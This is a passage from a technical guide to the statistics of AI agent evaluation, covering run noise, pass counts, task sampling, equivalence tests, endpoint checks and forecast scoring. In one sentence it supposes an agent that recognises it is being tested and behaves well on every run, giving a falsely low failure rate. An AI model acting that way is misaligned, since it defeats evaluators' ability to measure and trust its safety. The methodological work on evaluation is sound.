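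The formula can be checked against results from Bjarnason and colleagues, who measured a pass@1 of 34.4 percent for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To match that spread, the formula requires a pass^2 of about 23 percent. Pass^2 can be estimated by modelling how success chances vary between tasks with a smooth curve (a beta distribution). The estimate is 24.5 percent if the curve matches the published pass^5, and 26 percent if it matches pass@5. From these estimates, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points, which agrees with the measured value within its uncertainty of about a quarter.

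The formula assumes that runs are independent, so a measured standard deviation far above the prediction would suggest that something, such as a slow server, affects many tasks in the same pass. Otherwise, the results for individual tasks give the better estimate, because the standard deviation of a few overall scores can be quite inaccurate (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

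### How many passes it takes to detect a difference

Suppose two agents each complete n passes, and the score of a pass has standard deviation σ. The difference between their average scores then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). By the usual 5 percent criterion, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. For a real difference d to pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting d = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

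n ≈ 15.7 × σ²/d²

With σ = 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points requires 8.8 passes, rounded up to 9, and a difference of 1 point requires 36. The table gives the number of passes per agent that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated for the lowest, middle and highest standard deviations in their study.

| Standard deviation of a pass | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 | 2 | 1 |
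| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points | 51 | 13 | 3 |

With 500 tasks and two agents, nine passes per agent take 9,000 runs, and 36 passes take 36,000. Halving the difference to be detected between the agents quadruples the number of runs needed.

The same formula applies to repeated runs of a single task. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that detecting the largest differences they saw between scaffolds using the same model would take about 39 runs per scaffold with one model and 113 with another. Switching to a larger model from the same family had a clearer effect, raising the average score across three scaffolds by 0.0091, about seven times the standard error. But if a team ran each model once, the smaller model would score higher 28 percent of the time.

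These run counts are based on differences the researchers picked after seeing the results, which makes the differences look larger and the required number of runs smaller. For a new comparison, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise choosing the smallest difference that would change a decision and basing the number of runs on it.

Finding one good result takes far fewer runs than ranking agents does. In the same experiment, keeping the best of three attempts, excluding any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081.

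### Uncertainty about the tasks

Nine passes can establish which of two agents does better on these 500 tasks. Someone who wants to know which is better at fixing software has a further problem, because another 500 tasks might have been easier for one of them. Miller treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population, which gives the score from K passes a variance of

(B + W/K)/N

B is the variance between tasks of p, the probability of passing a task, and W is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks. Increasing the number of passes, K, reduces W/K but doesn't change B. For DeepSWE-preview, a spread of 1.5 points means that W is about 0.112. The total variance of a pass/fail result is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.226, so B is about 0.113.

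| Passes | Standard deviation from the runs | From the choice of tasks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After ten passes, further passes reduce the uncertainty very little. Only adding tasks can reduce what remains, because the number of tasks, N, divides both parts of the variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to divide 400 runs when the between-task variance B is five times the within-task variance W. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. The paper recommends repeating tasks only after using every available task.

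Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error. Software benchmarks often take many tasks from the same project, so they may have the same problem.

Wang notes that the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty when the tasks are themselves the goal, as with a published set of driving-test questions or a list of open problems in mathematics. This might apply to a safety evaluation if a policy names particular dangerous tasks. More often, the tasks represent a wider range of situations, and an error bar based only on repeated passes is too narrow. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for measuring noise this way.

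The public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranked 26 agents on 89 tasks, with at least five runs per task. A re-analysis that accounted for the choice of tasks found no significant difference in 24 of the 25 pairs of agents ranked next to each other. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62 and 67 percent. Treating all 52,104 runs as independent would have made the error bars half as wide.

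Neighbours on a leaderboard are bound to have close scores, so the result for all 325 possible pairs is a fairer summary. Of these pairs, 23 percent showed no significant difference, so the agents in most pairs could be distinguished, but the full ranking was not reliable. Two agents with no significant difference may still not be equally good, because a real gap of several points can easily go undetected with 89 tasks.

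### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose a single number for how the variance divides between tasks and runs, called the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = B/(B + W)

An ICC of 1 means that every run of a task ends the same way, so all the variation comes from differences between tasks. An ICC of 0 means that all tasks are equally hard for the agent, so results differ only by chance. The ICC is about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview and was between 0.5 and 0.8 in the Terminal-Bench re-analysis.

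Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6 percent correctly and had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.304, while GPT-5 answered 44.2 percent correctly and had an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate.

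That conclusion is too simple. For pass/fail results, W equals (1 − ICC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.092 for GPT-5. The score from one pass over the 26 questions would therefore have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's scores varied less because it nearly always failed. The ICC also depends on the benchmark, since adding trivial or impossible tasks would raise it without any change in the agent.

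An improvement in accuracy should be judged by its size relative to its standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that it is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too, which is too strict. The ICC is more useful for planning how to divide the budget, since repeating tasks helps when it is low and new tasks are the better choice when it is high. Measuring it takes many runs, though, and Mustahsan and colleagues found that it settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and after at least 32 on complex reasoning.

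### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes little. A paired comparison averages the per-task differences in score. According to Miller's formula, this lowers the variance whenever the agents tend to score low on the same tasks.

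The table gives the standard deviation of the difference in score between two hypothetical agents, both similar to DeepSWE-preview, whose chances of success on the 500 tasks have a correlation of 0.9.

| | One pass each | Nine passes each |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets of 500 tasks | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |
| The same 500 tasks | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |

Pairing reduces the uncertainty from the tasks, and averaging reduces the noise from the runs. Each helps much more when combined with the other. Wang finds the same on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A typical comparison there needs a difference of 11 points to be significant. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

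Another of Wang's examples compares two versions of a model, both trained from the same starting point, on SWE-Bench-Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend comparing single passes with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solves. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, agent A alone solves 60 and agent B alone solves 45, so A leads by 3 percentage points. If the agents were equally good, the difference between these two counts would have a standard deviation of about 10 (√105), so a difference of 15 could easily be chance.

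Readers of published results often have only the overall scores. Wang found across many pairs of models that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score, √(s(1 − s)/N), where s is the score and N is the number of tasks. For a score of 65 percent on 500 tasks, this is 2.1 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points from a single pass is not significant.

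### Shared random numbers

In some simulations, researchers can reduce the noise further by giving both versions of a system the same random numbers. If a draw that hurts one version also hurts the other, its effect cancels in the difference between their scores. When the two versions' luck on each task has correlation r, the variance due to the runs is multiplied by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of passes needed to detect a 2-point difference from nine to five.

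For agents, early divergence removes most of this benefit. Two runs with a shared seed use each random number for the same choice only while their texts match. Afterwards, the 500th number might help choose a file name in one run and a comma in the other. Two different models, or one model with two different prompts, usually diverge within a few tokens. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle and says that it works only on exactly the same model. Miller's formula for paired comparisons assumes that the two agents' random variation is uncorrelated, which is realistic for long runs.

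The two agents can still share some conditions outside the model. An evaluator can alternate them on the same servers, so that a server slowdown affects both, and start each pair of runs from the same copy of the environment.

Sharing also works if the change takes effect late in a run. To test a new warning that appears at step 20, the evaluator can save each run at that point and continue it both with and without the warning. Both continuations then share whatever the first 20 steps determined. In the earlier example, 41 percent of the outcome's variance was determined by step 20, so this design could remove up to 41 percent of the variance due to the runs.

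### Errors that every run shares

Repeated runs can agree closely and still be wrong. Hägele and colleagues divide error into bias² and variance, of which repeated runs reveal only the variance. They demonstrated this with 320 answers from the model o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When they averaged the answers in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but the bias stayed the same.

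Measuring bias requires a target, which in a benchmark comes from the grader. If a task's tests check for something missing from its instructions, every run may fail, which would make the spread on that task zero. In a safety evaluation, an agent that recognises it is being tested and behaves well in every run would produce a narrow spread around a failure rate that is too low.

Varying the grader or scaffold can make some shared errors show up as differences between results. But the runs still use the same model and share any errors common to every setup. Finding those errors requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as hand-checked trajectories or records of the agent's behavior in real use.

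Widening the error bar would be the wrong way to deal with such an error. If two laboratories' scores differ by 6 points because of a memory limit, an interval wide enough to cover both would treat a difference the laboratories could remove as if it were chance.

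## Checking that a changed setup still gives the same results

The Community Earth System Model (CESM), a climate model, gives bit-for-bit identical output when scientists rerun the same version on the same machine with the same number of processors. A new machine or compiler can change the rounding, which soon makes the simulated weather differ everywhere. Scientists then have to decide whether the simulated climate is still the same.

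To check a climate model on a new machine, scientists used to simulate about 400 years, compare the output with a run from a trusted machine, and ask a senior climate scientist for approval. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) replaced this slow and subjective process with a statistical test.

### The ensemble consistency test

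1. On a trusted machine, the developers run the model 151 times for one simulated year, each time with random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ in the starting temperatures. The weather in these runs diverges, but the climate should be the same.
2. For each run, they calculate the global annual average of 120 output variables and rescale each variable by its mean and standard deviation across the ensemble.
3. Many of the variables rise and fall together, so one unusual process could make dozens of them look unusual. Principal component analysis replaces them with uncorrelated combinations, called components. The test uses the first 50.
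4. Someone who wants to check a new setup runs it three times for one year and calculates the same components.
5. A component fails in a run if it lies more than two standard deviations from the ensemble mean. The setup fails if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

Baker and colleagues used simulation to choose thresholds that give a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent. A rough calculation gives a similar rate. If a component fails by chance in 5 percent of runs, it fails in at least two of three runs about 0.7 percent of the time. Among 50 independent components, three or more will do so about 0.6 percent of the time.

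All five changes that should have been harmless, such as a different compiler, passed. Of the 11 changes to physical settings that scientists expected to alter the climate, ten failed, with between 9 and 45 failing components each. The one that passed was a change to horizontal diffusion, which mainly affects small-scale features and extremes that global annual averages hide.

The test has also found real errors. A new version of the sea-ice code, which was not supposed to change the climate, failed on 19 or 20 components under three compilers, and the investigation uncovered several mistakes. An early version of the method led developers to a bug in the cloud code that appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order.

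Three of nine supported machines narrowly failed the test, with four or five failing components. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test eight times on two of them, some repeats passed and others failed. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) report in *Nine time steps* that a processor instruction that combines a multiplication and an addition caused the failures on one of the two. The machine passed when the instruction was disabled. Developers now also build the accepted ensemble from runs with several compilers, so that it includes more of the variation they consider harmless.

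### Nine time steps instead of a year

Milroy and colleagues found that a much shorter simulation is usually enough. Their version compares 108 variables after nine time steps of 30 minutes each, using an ensemble of 350 runs. Each run takes about a seventieth of the processor time of a one-year run.

The short test clearly detected the diffusion change, which the one-year test flagged in only 33 percent of repeated trials. The short test also flagged a change to the reflectivity of bare glacier ice in 96 percent of trials, although the change affected only 0.36 percent of grid cells. The one-year test flagged that change in 13 percent of trials.

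The short test is so sensitive that it also failed a new random-number generator that made no detectable difference over a year. It can also miss effects that take time to appear. Milroy and colleagues made the land and sea north of 57 degrees reflect no sunlight, which had little effect in the first hours of 1 January, when the region is almost dark. They had to construct such examples deliberately. They recommend running the short test first, then the one-year test if the short one fails.

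Ensemble testing is spreading, according to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025). In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026), Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro used a simplified form to check a Japanese climate model that Claude Code had translated into another programming language. They ran the old and new versions 100 times each and compared 59 quantities. In both ensembles, 95.3 percent of the values lay within two standard deviations of the old version's mean. Earlier, a short run of the whole model had exposed a missing calculation of surface temperature. Tests of the individual routines had missed it because they supplied the correct temperature as an input.

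### A version for agents

An evaluator who moves an agent benchmark to a new provider, GPU or container service can follow similar steps:

1. Run several passes on the accepted setup with new seeds. If the evaluator considers two types of GPU equally acceptable, the reference ensemble should include both.
2. Choose the summary quantities before seeing the results. Useful ones are the success rate on each task, the number of steps, the number of calls to each tool and the number of refusals.
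3. Run the new setup on the same tasks, alternating with reference passes where possible, so that any change in a hosted model affects both.
4. Compare the two sets with a permutation test. The evaluator calculates the difference between them, shuffles the labels "old" and "new" among the passes many times, and counts how often a shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.
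5. Apply a pass rule written down in advance.

Ten old and ten new passes can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, which is enough for a permutation test. Principal component analysis is less practical because it needs more runs than variables. With few passes, testing a handful of quantities and dividing the 5 percent false-alarm rate among them is simpler.

The missed diffusion change is a reason to check more than the average score. If a new container makes some tasks easier and others harder, the average may stay the same, but the sum of the squared differences in each task's success rate would still grow.

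The evaluator should also try the test on known cases, as Baker and colleagues did. The test should accept a set of passes that differ only in their seeds and reject a setup with far too little memory. Comparing only the first few tool calls would take less compute but would miss a memory limit that stops runs much later.

*AgentAssay* (2026) offers software for this kind of testing. The software compares summaries of agents' behaviour and adjusts the number of runs according to how much that behaviour varies. The paper reports that this reduces the number of runs needed for stable agents by a factor of four to seven.

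### What ten passes over 100 tasks can detect

Suppose each setup gets ten passes over the same 100 tasks, and the agent's results vary as much as DeepSWE-preview's. With 100 tasks instead of 500, the score from one pass has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The difference between two ten-pass averages has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the averages must differ by more than 2.9 points for the difference to be significant.

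| Real change in the success rate | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% |
| 2 points | 27% |
| 3 points | 52% |
| 4.2 points | 80% |
| 6 points | 98% |

The test would almost certainly detect a 6-point change like the one in Anthropic's memory experiment, but it would usually miss a 2-point change.

Individual tasks are harder to check. If a task succeeds ten times out of ten on the old setup and twice out of ten on the new one, the p-value is 0.0007. With 100 tasks to test, the threshold for each is 0.05/100, or 0.0005, so even a drop this large would not be statistically significant. Rare behaviour is also hard to check. If the rate of unsafe runs doubled from 1 to 2 percent on every task, a comparison of 1,000 runs per setup would detect the increase less than half the time.

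A larger reference ensemble makes the comparison more precise. With 40 reference passes and ten new ones, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.5 to 1.2 points. The evaluator can reuse the reference passes as long as the accepted setup hasn't changed.

### Showing that two setups are equivalent

Failing to find a significant difference is not evidence that two setups are equivalent. Suppose the new setup scores 1 point lower, with a 95 percent interval from 3.9 points lower to 1.9 points higher. The difference is not significant, but the new setup could still be noticeably worse. An evaluator could also make a significant difference less likely by running fewer passes.

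An equivalence test assumes that two setups differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision. They then run two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out that the new setup is worse by m or more and one to rule out that it is better by m or more. TOST shows equivalence if both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, that is, if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

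In the example, that interval is the observed difference plus or minus 2.5 points. A score 1 point lower gives an interval from −3.5 to +1.5, which shows equivalence within 5 points but not within 3. Even two identical setups will often fail a strict test:

| Margin | Chance of showing equivalence with ten passes each, if there is no real difference | Passes per setup for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
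| 2 points | 0% | 48 |
| 3 points | 28% | 22 |
| 5 points | 91% | 8 |

The last column comes from n ≈ 17.1 × σ²/m², where σ is the standard deviation of one pass. A real difference between the setups would increase the number needed.

With ten passes, a rule for accepting a changed setup might require equivalence within 5 points on the overall score and no significant difference in the pattern of successes across tasks, the number of steps, the mix of tools or the number of refusals. With a significance threshold of 1.25 percent for each of these last four, the rule would reject an identical setup at most about 14 percent of the time. If refusals matter to a safety claim, they need their own equivalence margin, for the same reason the score does.

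Claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Singh also tabulates how many questions an equivalence test needs, but the counts are too low. They are meant to give an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence when there is no real difference, but they give only 60 percent. For MMLU, a broad knowledge test, a 2-point margin requires about 3,000 questions, not the 2,164 listed.

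With enough data, a difference can be significant and still too small to matter. Mahajan (2021), in *Ensuring Statistical Reproducibility of Ocean Model Simulations*, compared two ensembles of an ocean model at every grid point. With 30 runs in each ensemble, the test always detected a change in one setting from 1,800 to 1,799, and Mahajan suggests that it may be too strict. *NOLLI* (2026) presents a set of puzzles in English and Korean, and tests both whether models' scores differ between the two languages and whether they are equivalent within a chosen margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly, but by at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models tested for equivalence were within the margin.

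Two systems can also have the same average score but succeed on different tasks. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, the compressed and original models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they answered different sets of questions correctly. For agents, the evaluator has to compare how often the two setups disagree with how often repeated passes on the same setup disagree.

The grading software needs to stay the same too. Singh changed only the program that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 23 to 57 percent.

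### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

When an evaluation moves to another provider, the model may be different. The provider might use a compressed version to save money, or its software might contain a mistake. *DiFR* cites a comparison of providers of the open model Kimi K2, in which some had only a 61 to 72 percent match with the reference on measures of tool calling.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. They send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider's endpoint, the address that receives requests. They then measure how similar pairs of answers are by counting the positions at which the text matches. The test statistic is

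average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

The test statistic should be close to zero if both sets of answers come from the same distribution. With ten answers to each of about 25 prompts, the test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting changes such as compression or watermarking.

Gao and colleagues applied this test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either of two number formats as correct, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both, and 11 did. These results are too old to show how common the problem is now, but each test cost less than a dollar, so an evaluator can easily repeat it.

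A failed check doesn't necessarily mean benchmark scores will change. In the coding test, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares tool choices instead of text. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one the model picks in 50 attempts at each of 20 situations. A permutation test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself.

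Providers sometimes add their own instructions to a user's prompt. In tests on five models, such instructions made AgentProv wrongly report a different model 7 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Gao and colleagues' method. AgentProv's lower rate is an advantage when checking whether a provider has swapped the model. A safety evaluator may prefer Gao and colleagues' more sensitive test, since hidden instructions can change an agent's behaviour even when the model is the same.

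If the provider lets users set the seed, *DiFR* can check individual tokens against a trusted copy. Within 300 tokens, it almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4 bits. But accepting several types of GPU as normal made small faults harder to find. With the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. An ensemble that includes more harmless variation gives fewer false alarms but can hide a real error.

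An endpoint can also change during an evaluation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints checked hourly for more than four months. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) makes such monitoring cheaper by finding prompts that produce near ties, where a tiny change in the model alters the output, and sending them repeatedly. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the output text. An evaluator could send a few such prompts before and after each pass to check whether the model changed during it.

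## Scoring probability statements about agent behaviour

The consistency tests compare finished runs, but people who rely on an agent usually want to know about future ones. Meteorologists have argued about how to grade forecasts since the nineteenth century, and their methods apply to agents with few changes.

### From a success rate to a forecast

DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 of 34.4 percent in R2E-Gym describes completed runs. It becomes a forecast only when someone states it for named future runs and then checks how they end. For example, an evaluator might say that the next run on each of the same 500 tasks, with the same model version and scaffold, has a 34.4 percent chance of success. The results can show whether that forecast was good. No result can count against the statement that the agent "has a success rate of 34.4 percent", because it doesn't say which runs it covers.

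A developer could issue such a forecast for the first 1,000 runs after a release. An evaluator could issue one for another laboratory's repeat of a test, and the agent could issue one for its current task. A score can encourage honesty only if the forecaster cares about it. Developers know the most about recent changes to the agent, but they may gain more from stating a low failure rate than they would lose from a poor score.

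The forecaster also has to define the observation in advance, including how crashed runs will be treated. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful example, using questions about news events. The forecasting model was given only material from before a cutoff date. A separate resolver then determined the outcome from later material, without access to the forecast.

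Forecasts of agent behaviour are normally scored against the grader's verdict, so the best forecast accounts for the grader's mistakes. If an agent behaves unsafely in 2 percent of runs, and the grader flags all of those plus 1 percent of the safe runs, a forecast of 3 percent will score better than the true 2 percent.

### The Brier score and the log score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about forecasters who were "playing the system". It is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out the weather, so a badly designed score can lead people to forecast something they don't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the temptation. In its modern form, which Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) give, it is the average of

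(f − y)²

where f is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Brier's own version is twice as large because it adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain".

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q. The expected squared and absolute errors are

- squared: q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)
- absolute: q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f = q + (1 − 2q)f

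The expected squared error is smallest when the stated probability f equals the probability q that the forecaster believes, so the forecaster does best by stating q. The expected absolute error is linear in f. If q is 0.3, this error increases with f, so the forecaster does best by stating 0 despite believing the probability is 0.3.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something other than their true belief. It is strictly proper if doing so always worsens their expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

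Under any strictly proper rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, but the rules penalise errors differently. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model to forecast, each with a different proper rule as the reward, and tested them on 965 new questions. Brier scores were 0.1648 for the copy trained on the Brier score and 0.1653 for the copy trained on the log score, down from 0.1861 before training. The log-score copy was better calibrated, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, compared with 5.7 for the Brier-score copy. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences like these could be due to chance.

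### Forecasting steps and costs

Evaluators may also want to forecast how many steps a run will take or how much it will cost. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to such quantities. For each possible number of steps z, the forecast implies a probability that the run will take at most z steps. The CRPS sums the squared errors of those probabilities over all z. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the CRPS is also strictly proper.

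If the forecast is a set of earlier runs, the CRPS is

average distance from the earlier runs to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two earlier runs

The second average covers all ordered pairs, including each run paired with itself. Suppose two earlier runs took 20 and 40 steps, and the next takes 50. The distances from the earlier runs to the outcome are 30 and 10, which average 20. The distances between the earlier runs are 0, 20, 20 and 0, which average 10. The CRPS is 20 − 10/2 = 15 steps. A forecast of exactly 30 steps would have scored 20.

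### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single Brier score doesn't show what is wrong with a set of forecasts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split it in 1973, which Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) set out in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*. The method groups the forecasts by stated probability:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

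- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of successes in each group. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of successes and the overall share. It is high if the forecaster can tell likely successes from likely failures.
- Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall share of successes. The forecaster can't change it.

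In this invented example, an evaluator has forecast 100 named runs, each on a different task.

| Stated chance of success | Runs | Successes | Observed share | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.002 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.018 | 0.072 |

The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.018 − 0.072 + 0.24 = 0.186. Stating 40 percent for every run would have scored 0.24, so the evaluator knew something about which tasks were hard. Most of the reliability error comes from overconfidence about the easy tasks. An evaluator can correct that by stating 70 percent for similar tasks in future, but needs to know more about the tasks to improve the resolution. Brier found the same kind of overconfidence in 85 rain forecasts. When the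 forecasters gave rain a chance of 80 percent or more, it fell only half the time.

Chance also affects the split. With three groups and 100 runs, a forecaster who couldn't tell the tasks apart would still have an average resolution of about 0.005. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used the split to compare five ways of organising a team of agents that forecast 100 prediction-market questions. Three of their five advance predictions about reliability and resolution were in the right direction. But no pairwise difference between the designs remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, so 100 questions were too few to rank the designs.

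### Forecasting from a few runs

The simplest forecast for a task is the share of earlier runs that succeeded. This share is the mean of an ensemble, so the formula for the squared error of an ensemble mean applies. With M independent earlier runs and a true chance of success p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p), and the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)(1 + 1/M)

Suppose a forecaster uses an agent's success rate over n independent runs of a task as the probability that the next run will succeed. If the true probability is p, the forecast's expected Brier score is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n), where lower is better. For a task with p = 0.5, this is 0.5 after one run, 0.3 after five and 0.275 after ten, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who knows p. A forecaster who treats one run as proof of what the next will do therefore has twice the expected score of one who knows p.

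For a whole benchmark, the evaluator can forecast each task separately or use the same forecast for all of them. For DeepSWE-preview, the estimated average of p(1 − p) is about 0.112, and the estimated variance of p between tasks is about 0.113. The table gives the expected score for the next run on each task, calculated from these numbers.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 34.4 percent for every task | 0.23 |
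| The result of one earlier run, stated as 0 or 100 percent | 0.22 |
| Halfway between that result and 34.4 percent | 0.17 |
| The share of five earlier runs that succeeded | 0.13 |
| The share of ten earlier runs that succeeded | 0.12 |
| The true chance for each task | 0.11 |

Predicting each task's outcome from a single run, taken at face value, scores hardly better than predicting the benchmark average for every task. Combining the two gives a much better score. The evaluator would then state 67 percent for a task the agent solved in its one run and 17 percent for a task it failed. Five runs per task already bring the score close to the best possible.

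The plain Brier score penalises having few runs, which is appropriate when someone will act on the stated probability. The penalty makes the comparison unfair when the score is used to judge which of two test environments better represents real use, and one has five runs per task while the other has 50. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) shows that the score can also favour the less representative environment. If an event happens 25 percent of the time in reality, a set of two simulated runs gets the best average score when the simulation never produces the event. With eight runs, the best-scoring simulation produces it 21 percent of the time. A test environment that makes an agent look too consistent could therefore score better than one that represents real use accurately.

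Ferro's correction removes this advantage. If s is the share of the M runs in which the event happened, the corrected score is

(s − y)² − s(1 − s)/(M − 1)

If three of five runs succeeded and the new run succeeds too, the plain score is 0.16, the correction is 0.06 and the corrected score is 0.10. With the correction, the faithful environment scores best on average whenever there are two or more runs. The correction assumes that the runs are independent, so it will be wrong if a slow server affects several of them at once. Ferro shows that no useful correction exists for some kinds of dependence.

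*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) explains a similar correction for the log score. The CRPS also has one, which leaves each run's distance to itself out of the average distance between earlier runs. In the steps example, this would lower the score from 15 to 10. Weather centres also train models with the corrected CRPS. In *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with an almost fully corrected version, using four ensemble members per training example in the early stages and two in the last.

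### Asking the agent how confident it is

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, scored the confidence that agents state in their own work. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks, with five runs of each task. After each run, the model received the run's full history and rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

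They measured calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. Calibration compares stated confidence with the observed success rate, much like Murphy's reliability. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. In one of their examples, an agent that gives all its work 70 percent confidence can be well calibrated but no help in finding the mistakes. If 70 percent of the work is correct, that agent's Brier score is 0.21, while an agent that gives correct work 95 percent confidence and incorrect work 30 percent scores 0.03.

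Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. But every model was severely overconfident on τ-bench, and for most of them, keeping only the high-confidence runs raised accuracy no more than keeping a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and the difference was modest. On GAIA, most models' confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones more reliably, but this discrimination had not clearly improved in newer models and had worsened in some of the latest. A model can therefore become better at estimating its overall success rate without becoming better at recognising which of its answers are wrong.

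Some apparent overconfidence comes from grading errors. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Calibration looked worse with those tasks included, because an agent appears overconfident when it confidently solves a task but is wrongly marked as failing.

The Brier score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent scores 0.09, while one that succeeds half the time and always states 50 percent scores 0.25. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but their stated probabilities don't distinguish successes from failures. A skill score makes the comparison fairer by dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty term and subtracting the result from 1, which gives both models a skill of 0.

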